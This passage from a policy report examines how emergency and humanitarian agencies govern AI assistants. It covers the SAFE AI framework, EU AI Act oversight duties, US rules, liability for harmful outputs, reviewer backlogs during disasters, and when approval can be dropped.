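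Few agencies seem to use co-design. McElhinney and colleagues write that consultation does happen, "but co-design mostly does not". In December 2024, they and local facilitators held focus groups with 193 people in Kenya's Kakuma refugee camp and the nearby Kalobeyei settlement. The participants wanted a say. "We need to be involved in decisions because we refugees are the ones affected," one said. The discussions were a pilot and relied on trust that the charity FilmAid Kenya had built over years. There was no live tool, so the pilot couldn't test whether co-design makes a tool more accurate.

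Co-design may also leave disputes unresolved. If two districts need the same water truck, each has reason to prefer a ranking that favours it, and a pause requested by one could delay help for the other. The agency should agree in advance how it will handle such conflicts. It also has to do most of the co-design before a flood, because people who have just lost their homes have more urgent needs to deal with.

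### How SAFE AI fits with other humanitarian rules

SAFE AI leaves much of data protection to existing guidance. McElhinney and colleagues refer agencies to the data protection handbook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), OCHA's data responsibility guidelines, and guidance from the Inter-Agency Standing Committee, which coordinates humanitarian policy among UN bodies and other organisations. These documents cover how an agency collects, protects and shares information, and SAFE AI adds questions about what a model does with that information.

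For example, a family may have agreed to share its address with an agency for food deliveries. Under SAFE AI, using that address to train or run a model counts as a new use, and the agency must tell the family first. A separate data protection assessment can show whether the address is secure, but not whether the model ranks the family's needs correctly.

SAFE AI's approach to community involvement builds on the Standing Committee's commitments on accountability to affected people and on the Core Humanitarian Standard, a set of commitments for aid organisations. Agencies can therefore use their existing complaints desks and community meetings, but they need to make sure staff there know which decisions involve AI and whom to contact about them.

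An organisation's internal policy can bind its staff more directly than a shared framework, because managers can enforce it. Under the *Internal AI Governance Policy and Framework* (2026) of HURIDOCS, a human rights organisation, staff who use AI to generate internal content should name the tool, explain what they used it for and affirm that a person reviewed the output before sharing it. They must not put sensitive or partner data into AI tools without review and approval.

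This kind of rule is quick to apply and easy for a relief agency to adopt, but "a human reviewed this" may mean that someone spent an hour with the sources or glanced at the output for ten seconds. An agency could improve the rule by having reviewers note which sources they opened and whether they contacted anyone at the location.

Staff from OCHA, the ICRC, the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, and NetHope, a technology consortium of aid organisations, contributed expertise to SAFE AI, as did Annan of the International Rescue Committee. Their involvement suggests that the framework draws on practical experience, but does not commit their employers to following it. Large organisations can keep their own approval rules and use the Transparency Card to present the results in a common format. A donor could then compare two agencies' tools without first learning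 each agency's internal procedures.

### Is a voluntary framework strong enough?

An agency that adopts SAFE AI but applies it badly faces no penalty under the framework. Agencies currently approve and monitor their own tools and decide whether to keep using them. The developers plan an independent audit body, but on its website, CDAC Network still describes independent assurance as the next step.

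McElhinney and colleagues reply that the Cards will give future auditors something to inspect, and that donors can enforce the rules in the meantime. A donor can refuse to fund a proposal that has no risk tier, require a completed impact assessment, or make an agency retire a harmful tool as a condition of further funding. This could work well for direct grants, but it works less well for pooled funds because they currently carry no conditions on AI governance. Pooled funds combine money from several donors and often reach the groups closest to affected people. Donors may also be pressing an agency to adopt AI, which makes them less reliable at preventing hasty adoption.

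Researchers at the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative argue more broadly that ethical guidance and later oversight protect people only weakly unless they come with enforceable duties. A donor's grant conditions and a supplier's contract do create duties, but mainly to the donor and the agency. A family left off an aid list usually can't enforce either.

The developers of SAFE AI accept much of this. They write that the sector needs more than "any voluntary framework can generate alone", including money and political commitment for independent checks. An earlier briefing, *The governance gap in humanitarian AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve, 2026), also argued that separate agency policies cannot close the gap. The remaining disagreement is over what a voluntary framework can achieve in the meantime. It can give staff grounds to refuse a bad tool and leave a record for someone to challenge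 later. Binding law matters because the family would otherwise have no remedy if the agency ignored its own promises.

Cost is another obstacle. According to industry estimates from May 2025, one thorough assurance exercise takes six weeks and costs £100,000 to £150,000. If ten agencies used the same assistant and split the bill, each would pay £10,000 to £15,000, but would still need to test it on its own data and languages. For Tier 2 tools, McElhinney and colleagues suggest a cheaper combination of the supplier's evidence, the agency's own sample tests and a review by another agency or a university. This is a reasonable compromise if the reviewers test the tool's answers as well as read its paperwork.

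An assessment that takes weeks would be useless if it began when the flood did. The framework can be used both during a crisis and to prepare for one, so an agency can approve a narrow use before the flood season. But a natural disaster that changes operating conditions is itself a reason to reassess immediately, so the agency also needs a short version of the assessment ready for the first day. It might check whether the data feeds work, whether new languages or places have appeared, and whether the reviewers are still available. If any check finds a problem, the owner can limit the tool to the uses that remain safe.

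### Has any framework changed a deployment?

The SAFE AI framework describes how agencies should make decisions, but its documents so far offer little evidence that it has improved those decisions. Version 1.1 of the tools has no library of validated case studies, and a shared collection of Transparency Cards is planned for the next phase.

Signpost provides some indirect evidence that internal governance can matter. Before SAFE AI existed, Signpost's rule against untested direct answers and its protection officers' objection to commanding language both changed how its chatbot worked, although nobody measured how much harm these changes prevented.

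Less encouragingly, Seattle's fire department launched its emergency call system despite a written warning about bias. A formal launch decision might have helped if it had required someone to resolve the warning first.

Better evidence would include how many tools agencies rejected, redesigned or paused because of an assessment, and why. Comparing agencies that use SAFE AI with those that don't would be less informative, because careful agencies are probably more likely to adopt it. A donor funding 20 similar tools could instead choose ten at random to go through the full process first. The process encourages staff to report more incidents, so counting reports would be misleading. Outside reviewers would instead need to check a random sample of outputs from all 20 tools and visit some of the places the tools had ranked last.

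## What do laws and government rules require of emergency agencies?

Binding rules for AI in emergency agencies are taking effect slowly. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed ones, but its main duties for tools that sort emergency calls or dispatch crews don't apply until December 2027. In the United States, a White House memorandum covers FEMA but not the county offices that handle most emergencies. If a wrong instruction hurts someone, compensation depends mainly on general liability law, most of which predates these tools.

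### Emergency tools that the EU treats as high-risk

The AI Act regulates a system mainly according to what its provider, usually the developer, intends it to do. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer. Both have extra duties when the use is high-risk. *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the high-risk uses. Point 5(d) covers tools that evaluate and classify emergency calls, tools that dispatch first responders or set dispatch priorities, and emergency patient triage systems.

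Each member state decides which organisations count as emergency first response services. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) suggest that these may include search, rescue and evacuation organisations, and operations centres that manage disaster information. The rule could therefore apply well beyond the call centres that answer 112, the European emergency number.

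A tool can be high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. The Commission's examples include software that listens to a call and helps the call-taker recognise a life-threatening emergency. The Copenhagen software that flagged suspected cardiac arrests did much the same. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, so it can't by itself take the system out of the high-risk class.

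By contrast, point 5(d) doesn't cover software that transcribes a panicked caller's speech and picks out keywords without judging how urgent the call is. It also doesn't cover general flood forecasting or training simulations.

Some tools fall within a listed use but qualify for an exemption because they do only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for someone else's assessment. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, says a tool is not preparatory if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation. A listed system that profiles individuals can't use the exemption. The law firm Steptoe says exempt systems still have to go into an EU database, though with less information than before.

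These examples are non-binding guidance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised final guidelines by the end of 2026, but none seem to have appeared by early December.

### Does a situation-report copilot count?

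The table applies the draft guidelines to five uses of an assistant during a flood.

| Use | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise rainfall, shelter places and agencies' work | Not high-risk | It has no link to dispatch |
| Combine crews' reports of where casualties are | Listed, but exempt | It organises known facts without ranking the casualties |
| Interpret flood-risk data before commanders place pumps | Listed, but exempt | It prepares an assessment that analysts and a commander make |
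| Recommend how many rescue crews each district gets | High-risk | It gives a clear recommendation on dispatch |
| Sort emergency calls by urgency | High-risk | It evaluates and classifies calls |

A copilot that only drafts a situation report is therefore probably not subject to the high-risk duties. The Commission doesn't discuss situation reports, so this is an inference from the closest examples. The copilot would probably be subject to those duties if it ended its draft with "send two boats to the east bank first".

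With a language model, presenting facts is harder to distinguish from evaluating them than the examples suggest. A summary that opens with District A and omits District B in effect ranks A above B, even if it makes no recommendation. An agency relying on such a summary could send its boats to the wrong district while complying with the exemption as the Commission describes it.

Under the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a tool that summarises medical reports for a public benefits officer is exempt, but the officer must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. An operations centre could adopt this useful safeguard for summaries that affect where crews go. It would take extra time, because officers use summaries largely to avoid reading the originals.

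A separate entry in the list, point 5(a), covers tools that public authorities, or bodies acting for them, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance. The Commission includes tools that assess applications and rank them when money or staff are short. A government AI assistant that ranks families affected by flooding for emergency grants could therefore be high-risk even though it never dispatches anyone. A charity distributing its own food parcels would probably fall outside this point unless it was acting for a public authority.

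Under Article 25 of the Act, an agency deploying a general-purpose system becomes its provider, with heavier duties, if it gives the system a new, high-risk purpose. A fire service that configured an ordinary chatbot to sort emergency calls would have to meet the provider's requirements for testing, documentation and risk management. It is less clear whether this also applies when one officer pastes six calls into a chatbot and asks which is the most urgent. A written limit on permitted uses would at least show that the agency had not intended such use.

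### What the AI Act means by human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the oversight rule, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

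- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output, so a dispatch system could send ambulances automatically while an officer supervises, if that level of oversight matched the risk. The Act requires two people to confirm certain remote biometric identification matches, such as a face recognised in a crowd, before anyone acts on them, but it has no equivalent rule for evacuation routes or ambulance dispatch.

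Article 14 also does not set a minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors, or a minimum time for review. The Pakistani trial suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. An agency still has to measure its oversight to know whether it works.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an agency that deploys an AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An officer who may object to a bus's route but can't hold the bus would lack the necessary authority. The agency must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

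The agency must also ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that it controls that data. This matters for places that send no reports. If a high-risk tool ranks districts for rescue using only mobile phone reports, an agency that knows one district has lost its phone mast would struggle to defend the ranking. The duty is weaker when another organisation supplies the data, and there is no numerical test of "sufficiently representative".

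If the agency has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. It must report serious incidents immediately.

Public authorities can't use a listed high-risk system if it must be registered in the EU database and isn't. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. If these duties had applied in Seattle, the fire department probably could not have lawfully kept its call-monitoring AI secret from the public.

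The penalties are less certain because member states decide how far public authorities can be fined. A vendor and a fire service that both break the rules may therefore face very different consequences.

### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, including emergency calls and dispatch. For AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, including some medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The later date may therefore apply to a triage tool that is also a medical device.

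Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Under the Act, a system that meets an official European standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. That standard covers how providers manage quality, so it does little to help a dispatch centre decide how accurate a call-sorting tool should be.

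If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. But for systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A fire service that bought an existing call-sorting tool in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before the main duties applied.

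It is unclear whether replacing an assistant's underlying language model, as some suppliers do every few months, counts as a significant design change. There is a good case that it does, because a new model can change every answer, but a supplier would have an obvious reason to call it maintenance. An agency can avoid depending on how this is settled by putting the Article 14 and Article 26 duties in its contract from the start.

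Some parts of the Act already apply to emergency agencies. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but the 2026 regulation softened this duty, so they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Since August 2026, providers have also had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

Article 50, also in force, requires agencies to disclose when text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest is AI-generated. An agency is exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A flood warning that a duty officer has checked and issued in the agency's name therefore needs no AI label. The exemption gives agencies a reason to have a person review warnings, but the rule sets no standard for how thorough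 the review must be.

### The federal rules in the United States

The United States has no close equivalent of the AI Act's emergency provisions. Instead, the White House Office of Management and Budget sets minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI in Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The memorandum gave agencies one year to adopt these practices and required them to stop using high-impact tools that didn't comply.

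Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as safety, civil rights or access to critical government services. As in the EU, human oversight alone doesn't take a tool out of this category. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact in certain areas, including safety-critical functions of emergency services and decisions on requests for critical federal benefits. An agency can rebut the presumption by documenting why a particular use doesn't meet the definition.

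An agency must test a high-impact AI tool before using it, assess its likely effects in writing and monitor it afterwards. It must also train the operators, provide suitable human oversight, give affected people a way to appeal where appropriate, and seek feedback from users and the public. The tool needs a fail-safe that reduces the risk of serious harm, where feasible. These duties resemble the EU's, but they come from an executive memorandum that a later administration can withdraw without passing a law.

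FEMA has to follow the memorandum because it is part of the Department of Homeland Security. Using AI to decide whether a family qualifies for disaster aid would almost certainly be high-impact. FEMA's trial of AI for drafting hazard mitigation plans is less clearly high-impact, because local governments and FEMA staff were to review the drafts well before anyone built a flood wall. A situation-report copilot would probably not be high-impact if officials used it alongside other sources, but it could become so if they moved rescue teams based on its summary alone.

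The American test is based on how people use a tool, whereas the AI Act starts with the use the provider intended. This makes the American test better at identifying a note-taking assistant that has gradually become a planning tool, but only if someone in the agency notices the change and reclassifies the tool.

A department's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular use only if the officer finds in writing that following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. A hurricane could plausibly justify waiving a lengthy public consultation. Waiving all testing would be much harder to justify, since nobody would then know whether the tool was making the response worse.

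### What states require of local agencies

The federal memorandum doesn't bind a county operations centre that buys its own AI assistant, even if the county later receives federal disaster money. A grant may carry its own conditions, and the county's other obligations depend on which state it is in.

Montana has one of the clearer rules, a 2025 law (House Bill 178) that restricts how state and local government bodies use AI. It requires a person in a responsible position to review AI decisions or recommendations that could affect someone's rights, duties or privileges. The review requirement would plausibly cover a recommendation to deny emergency housing to a family. It is less likely to cover a summary of road conditions, although an error in that summary could be more dangerous.

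Texas took a different approach the same year with Senate Bill 1964, which directs the state's information department to write a code of ethics and minimum standards for state and local bodies that use AI as a controlling factor in consequential decisions. Neither law was written specifically for emergency operations. Many local agencies elsewhere have only general rules on privacy, public records, discrimination and purchasing. A county lawyer should check these rules before a flood, because a chatbot conversation may be a public record that the agency has to keep.

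### Who answers for a harmful instruction

Suppose an AI assistant reports to an operations centre that River Road is open. A planning officer puts the route in an order, the commander approves it, and a bus drives into deep water, injuring several passengers. The vendor supplied faulty software, the agency skipped its tests, and the commander had ten minutes to call the fire crew but didn't.

No legal system holds the assistant itself responsible. Liability falls on people and organisations, and more than one can be liable for the same injury. Breaking the AI Act can lead to penalties or an order to withdraw a tool, but the Act has no compensation scheme for injured people. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

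In the EU, the passengers' claim against the vendor will often be easier under the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people must prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the vendor was careless. The vendor can't reduce its liability to the passengers merely because someone else, such as the commander, also contributed to the accident.

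It is harder to decide whether a wrong answer makes the software defective. In *KRONE*, a 2021 case, the Court of Justice held that inaccurate health advice in a printed newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. A vendor could argue that "River Road is open" is likewise just bad information. The passengers could reply that the software was designed to retrieve current reports but didn't. Their argument looks stronger if the assistant failed to use a newer report in its own database, and weaker if it accurately repeated the only report the agency had given it.

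American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product under product liability law. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed where they concerned its app's design. That was an early ruling about one consumer product. A vendor selling to the federal government may have a further defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the vendor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

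Older laws limit claims against American public agencies. Under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, the federal government isn't liable for claims based on discretionary decisions in disaster relief, meaning those that involve judgement and policy. Federal employees generally aren't personally liable for negligence within the scope of their jobs, and the government replaces them as the defendant in such lawsuits. California's Emergency Services Act gives the state and its local governments similar protection for discretionary decisions. Protection varies in other states, and some remove it for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct.

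In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that when a federal policy prescribes a specific course of action, an agency has no discretion for the law to protect. A passenger could therefore argue that FEMA had no discretion to skip the testing required by the White House memorandum. The government could answer that the memorandum lets agencies decide what counts as adequate testing, or that it creates no duties to the public. No court seems to have decided this point yet for an AI tool used in disaster response.

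In Europe, national law determines when a public authority or its staff must pay compensation for carelessness. Courts commonly consider what a reasonable official would have done with the time and information available. The commander's approval is evidence of responsibility, but not that the commander had a fair chance to find the error. If the screen hid the date of the road report and the agency allowed 30 seconds for review, blaming the commander would leave both problems uncorrected.

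Contracts affect who finally pays. A contract may cap what the vendor owes the agency or require one to reimburse the other, but it usually can't remove the rights of passengers who never signed it. Agencies often have little evidence to use in negotiations. A RAND study by Jensen and colleagues found that few AI products for emergency management offer governance assurances that a buyer can verify. Test results, the model version and a log of what each person saw would help a court determine whether the software, the data or the decision was at fault.

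### When the agency has immunity

The injured person may be unable to sue if the agency belongs to the United Nations. Under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, the UN is immune from legal process unless it waives its immunity. UN officials are also immune for their official acts. A national court would therefore normally dismiss a claim that a UN agency's AI assistant had sent aid to the wrong village, however strong the evidence.

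The same convention requires the UN to provide other ways of settling private-law disputes, such as injury claims. This duty is hard to enforce. After UN peacekeepers were linked to the cholera outbreak that began in Haiti in 2010, the UN refused to consider victims' claims for compensation. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), a US appeals court upheld the UN's immunity even though the UN had offered the victims no other way to settle their claims.

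Most charities don't have this protection. In 2015, an Oslo court found the Norwegian Refugee Council grossly negligent over the kidnapping of an employee, Steve Dennis, in Kenya, and ordered it to compensate him. That case concerned an employer's duty to its staff. A family left off a food list would find it harder to win compensation, because a charity usually has no legal duty to help a particular family.

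A UN agency's immunity doesn't automatically protect its software supplier, so an injured person might still sue the company. But they would have to find a court that could hear the case and obtain records that the UN may refuse to release. For most people left out of a UN agency's ranking, the only realistic remedy is to complain to the agency's own complaints desk.

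## What happens when there is no time, staff or connection for human review?

Rules on human oversight depend on someone being available to review the assistant's output. In a large disaster there may be too few reviewers, or no working connection to reach them. A team then has to decide which guidance to check, which to use unchecked and when to work without the assistant, and these decisions are much easier to make in advance.

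### How a backlog builds up

Suppose three reviewers take five minutes per item, so together they clear 36 items an hour. On the first night of a flood, the assistant produces 90 an hour, and the backlog grows by 54 an hour. After four hours, 216 items are waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue will wait six hours. By then a road report may be useless, even if it was right when the assistant wrote it.

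Errors that reviewers miss add to the queue because someone has to repair the damage. If one approved item in ten later takes the same team 20 minutes to fix, each item takes seven minutes on average and the team clears only about 26 an hour.

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a team that checks AI drafts and later repairs the errors it missed. In one example, a task takes an hour by hand and an average of 51 minutes with AI, but a few tasks come back and take far longer, which delays everything behind them. As a result, tasks wait longer with AI than without it unless the manual team would be busy more than about 76% of the time. For a team that is already overloaded, AI can stop the backlog growing only if review and expected repairs together take less time than doing the job by hand, however fast the AI produces the first draft.

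The three reviewers could clear all 90 items by spending two minutes on each, but hurried reviewers tend to miss more errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated approval requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Reviewers may also skip items altogether, and Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be a reasonable response to a long queue. In their model, a reviewer checks a draft only if its apparent chance of error is above a threshold:

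threshold = cost of the reviewer's time ÷ (effectiveness of review × harm from a missed error)

As the queue grows, every minute a reviewer spends on one draft delays more of the others, so a draft needs a higher chance of error to justify a check. In one simulation, that threshold rose from about 11% to 33% as risky drafts became more common. A reviewer would then pass, without checking it, a draft with a one-in-four chance of being wrong. The model has not been tried on an emergency team, but disasters tend to bring more work and harder cases at the same time.

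### Four ways to shorten the queue

The team can produce less, sort items by how serious an error would be, check only a sample of the low-risk ones, or borrow reviewers. The first three build on one another, and borrowing reviewers is an alternative to them. The table applies these remedies to the invented example.

| Remedy | Reviews needed per hour | Effect on the backlog | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
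| Stop 30 outputs an hour that nobody needs | 60 | Grows by 24 an hour | Some background information is lost |
| Review the 24 most serious items first | 60 | Still grows by 24, but only low-risk items wait long | Someone has to sort the items correctly |
| Check six of the 36 low-risk items at random | 30 | Stops growing | 30 items an hour go out unchecked |
| Borrow five more reviewers | 90 | Stops growing | Other offices may have nobody to lend |

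Having the assistant produce less is the best first step because it has the fewest drawbacks. Many teams could replace an hourly summary of every district with one sent only when something changes. The summary should still list the districts that have sent no reports.

Sorting items for human review works if the rules are simple and fixed in advance. For example, a rule could put anything that moves people, changes medical care or withdraws aid at the front of the queue. If the assistant judges the consequences itself, it may label a dangerous item as routine, and then nobody reviews it.

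Random checks show how often low-risk items are wrong, but they don't catch errors in items outside the sample. If 5% of the 30 items left unchecked each hour contain errors, three errors go out every two hours. That may be tolerable for meeting notes but not for shelter addresses.

The number of human checks can vary with how much work is waiting for review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) describes an algorithm for social media platforms that weighs the harm from an unreviewed post against the delay that another review would add. The algorithm also accounts for reviewers seeing only the posts the software selects, which can give a misleading picture of the rest. An emergency team has the same reason to keep checking a few randomly chosen AI outputs when it is overloaded.

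The team also needs spare time, because messages arrive in bursts. In Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, the average wait depends on the share of time the team is busy divided by the share it is free. At 30 reviews an hour, the three reviewers are busy 83% of the time. At 35, they are busy 97% of the time, and the average wait is seven times as long. A manager who fills the team's spare time with extra checks may therefore delay the urgent ones.

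### Few people to borrow

Emergency agencies often lend each other staff, but a major disaster can use up the reserve. *FEMA Workforce* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that only 4% of FEMA's incident management workforce was available to deploy in November 2024, after hurricanes Helene and Milton. On 4 July 2025, when deadly floods hit Texas, the figure was 15%. The 4% figure predates the staff cuts of 2025, so two disasters in quick succession can exhaust even a larger workforce.

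More than 4,300 employees left FEMA in the 2025 fiscal year, 55% more than the year before. Between October 2025 and mid-May 2026, the agency hired 134 people and lost 2,545. It expected about 240 helpers from other federal agencies for the 2026 hurricane season, down from 600 in 2025. FEMA officials told GAO that the agency had also lost experience and institutional knowledge through the departures. A reviewer borrowed from another agency can check dates and sources but may not have local knowledge, such as which road floods first.

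Humanitarian agencies have cut staff too. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, budgeted for 16,126 posts in 2025, 12,051 in 2026 and 8,540 in 2027, according to *UN refugee agency scales back posts and budget for 2027, documents show* (Farge, 2026). A spokesperson said that many of these posts were never filled, so the actual fall in staff is smaller than the fall in budgeted posts. *The 2026 Global Humanitarian Overview*, from OCHA, reports that the sector laid off thousands of staff in 2025.

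None of these figures covers people who review AI output, but they suggest that an agency shouldn't plan to call in extra reviewers without a list of names and a promise from their employers. Agencies that are short of staff also have more reason to use an AI assistant, and may be less able to check its output.

### When waiting does more harm than the error

A review can cost lives if people need the guidance before the reviewer gets to it. A check is worthwhile when:

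chance of error × harm from an error × share of errors caught > cost of waiting

Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, an error does 100 units of harm, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors. Checking an output then prevents an average of 0.05 × 100 × 0.8 = 4 units of harm. If each minute of delay does 0.2 units of harm, a five-minute check with no queue does one unit, so it is worth doing. With the 54-item backlog that builds up in the first hour, the same output waits 90 minutes before its five-minute check, and the delay does 19 units of harm. Using the output unchecked would then do less harm on average than leaving it in the queue, but moving it to the front would be better still. A full calculation would also count the good outputs that reviewers wrongly reject.

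The arithmetic is simple, but a team in a disaster will rarely know any of the four quantities.

- **Chance of error.** A rate measured in calm conditions may be too low. An officer of the International Association of Emergency Managers told Daftari (2026), in *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response*, that vendors often use controlled scenarios and clean data in demonstrations. Real data can get worse just when people need it: WFP, the UN's food agency, warns that access constraints and funding shortfalls are putting the integrity of data systems at risk.
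- **Harm.** An average of 100 units could come from 95 errors that do five units of harm each and five that do 1,905. A team that has seen only the common kind would value the check at 0.2 units instead of four.
- **Share of errors caught.** Almost nobody has measured this in disaster response. If it falls from 80% to 40% on a busy night, the check is worth half as much.
- **Cost of waiting.** Ten minutes may cost nothing until the water reaches the only road out, and then cost everything.

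The Texas floods show how hard it is to estimate how long an alert was delayed, even afterwards. At 4.22 am on 4 July 2025, a firefighter in Kerr County asked for an alert telling residents to find higher ground. "Stand by, we have to get that approved with our supervisor," the dispatcher replied, in a recording reviewed by CBS News. According to the sheriff's testimony, reported by The Texas Tribune (2025), a sergeant approved the alert one minute later, but it didn't go out for another 40 minutes. The Texas Tribune later reported on county records that show an alert at 4.40 am, which would make the delay about 18 minutes.

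On either account, approval took very little of that time. Two dispatchers were handling many emergency calls, and someone still had to send the message. It is also unclear how many people a faster alert would have saved. The first emergency call from Camp Mystic, where 27 campers and counsellors died, had come at 3.57 am, and officials later noted that the camp had no mobile service.

Los Angeles County had a similar problem in January 2025. PBS SoCal reports that just before midnight, hours before the alerts went out, firefighters suggested evacuating the area of Altadena west of Lake Avenue. McChrystal Group's *Los Angeles Windstorm and Fire Event Alert and Evacuations After Action Review* found no single point of failure, and blamed unclear authority and procedures combined with limited resources. The delay did not come from checking AI output in either county, and removing a review step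 would have done little to relieve overloaded dispatchers or clarify who could decide.

Approval can still be the bottleneck. From June 2025 to April 2026, the Secretary of Homeland Security had to approve every contract and grant above $100,000, and some FEMA officials told GAO that this delayed grants. An agency should therefore time each step of its process before deciding that review is slowing it down.

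### Should a proven assistant act without approval?

The best argument for dropping human approval is that some useful actions are too fast or too numerous for anyone to approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people can't approve each action as AI agents carry out longer and more complex tasks. It recommends matching oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action, and relaxing approval only as an agent proves reliable.

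The US Geological Survey (USGS) earthquake warning system, ShakeAlert, already sends alerts without human approval, because waiting for approval may delay a warning until after the shaking. On 4 December 2025 it warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that never happened. USGS (2026) attributes the error to a combination of issues. The Washington Times (2025) reports that this was the first false alarm in more than 170 alerts since 2019. Most people would probably accept that rate of false alarms in exchange for a few seconds to take cover.

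Better models strengthen the argument. If the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the check in the earlier example is worth 0.4 units instead of four, which is less than the one unit lost to a five-minute delay. Limited permissions reduce the possible harm further. An assistant might be allowed to order up to three water trucks a day from one depot but have no access to evacuation messages. If it sends a truck to the wrong village, a dispatcher can turn the truck round. Reviewers also have more time for irreversible decisions.

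The first objection is that rare errors can be severe. If a mistake in an evacuation route could do 10,000 units of harm, the same check is worth 40 units even at an error rate of 0.5%. A good record on water trucks is weak evidence about evacuations, which may be too rare to build up a record. ShakeAlert is also easier to judge because it does one narrow job and everyone soon knows whether the ground shook, while an assistant that ranks districts may leave one out for weeks before anyone finds out.

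An assistant acting without review can also repeat a mistake many times. An officer who misreads a road report sends one truck the wrong way, but an assistant that makes the same mistake may send 20 before anyone notices. Limits on each action won't prevent this, so the agency also needs a limit on the total, such as sending no more than a third of its trucks to one area without approval.

Actions that look reversible may soon become irreversible. A dispatcher can't recall a truck once its driver is out of radio range, or recover food once families have eaten it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent takes an irreversible action before asking, the person receives a notification but has no control over the action.

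Staff may also lose skills they no longer use. An officer who has spent two years watching an assistant plan routes will probably be slower at planning them by hand, and a new colleague may never have learned how. No one seems to have measured this in emergency teams, but it matters more for an agency like FEMA, where 58 senior executives left in about a year, up from an average of just under 13 a year.

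Requiring approval doesn't solve all of these problems, since a reviewer who sees only what the assistant displays may still approve the wrong truck. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that human review is meaningful only if the reviewer has an independent view of what the system is doing. Evidence on how well people supervise agents at work is also limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most studies use artificial tasks or are mainly conceptual.

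On balance, an agency has good reason to stop requiring human approval for frequent, low-risk actions if someone quickly learns the result and can still reverse the action. At 40 orders a day, a team would need about eight days to compare 300 orders with what drivers found. A person should continue to approve each action involving evacuations, medical priorities or decisions to withhold aid.

Some of those decisions can't wait for a reviewer either, but people can review them in advance. Officials might agree in spring that if the river passes four metres at a certain gauge, every phone in six named streets gets a message they have already written. After the Kerr County flood, some Texas lawmakers showed interest in such automatic alerts. The system doesn't depend on a language model's judgement or on an official being awake, though a broken gauge could still cause a false alarm.

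### When the connection fails

Floods and storms often cut the connections that AI products depend on. Jensen and colleagues found that about 78% of the products in their RAND study need a continuous online connection. Another 11% can handle short interruptions, and only 10% work fully offline. Even an office with working internet can lose access to its assistant if the supplier's servers fail or the same storm hits the supplier's data centre.

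Technical help may be hard to get at night. In the same study, 68% of the companies did not publicly advertise round-the-clock help, though some may offer it in a contract, so a buyer should ask. Jensen and colleagues also suggest asking what happens if the connection drops for ten minutes or for a day, how much uptime the company guarantees, whether its servers are in more than one region, and what customers can do if all the servers fail. In RAND's *Can AI Change How We Deal with Disasters?* (2026), a podcast about the study, Glen Woodbury adds that such demands can overwhelm small offices without dedicated technology, legal or data staff.

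A partial failure can be more dangerous than a complete one because it is harder to notice. If road reports stop arriving while the assistant keeps running, it may go on answering from the last ones it received. The automatic check on the age of road reports matters most in this situation.

An assistant on a local server would keep working if the internet failed, but it couldn't get news from a place that nobody can reach. During the Kerr County flood, officials in a group text chat shared overly optimistic information about Camp Mystic and took more than 20 minutes to realise that it might be false. An assistant summarising the chat during that time would probably have repeated the same information.

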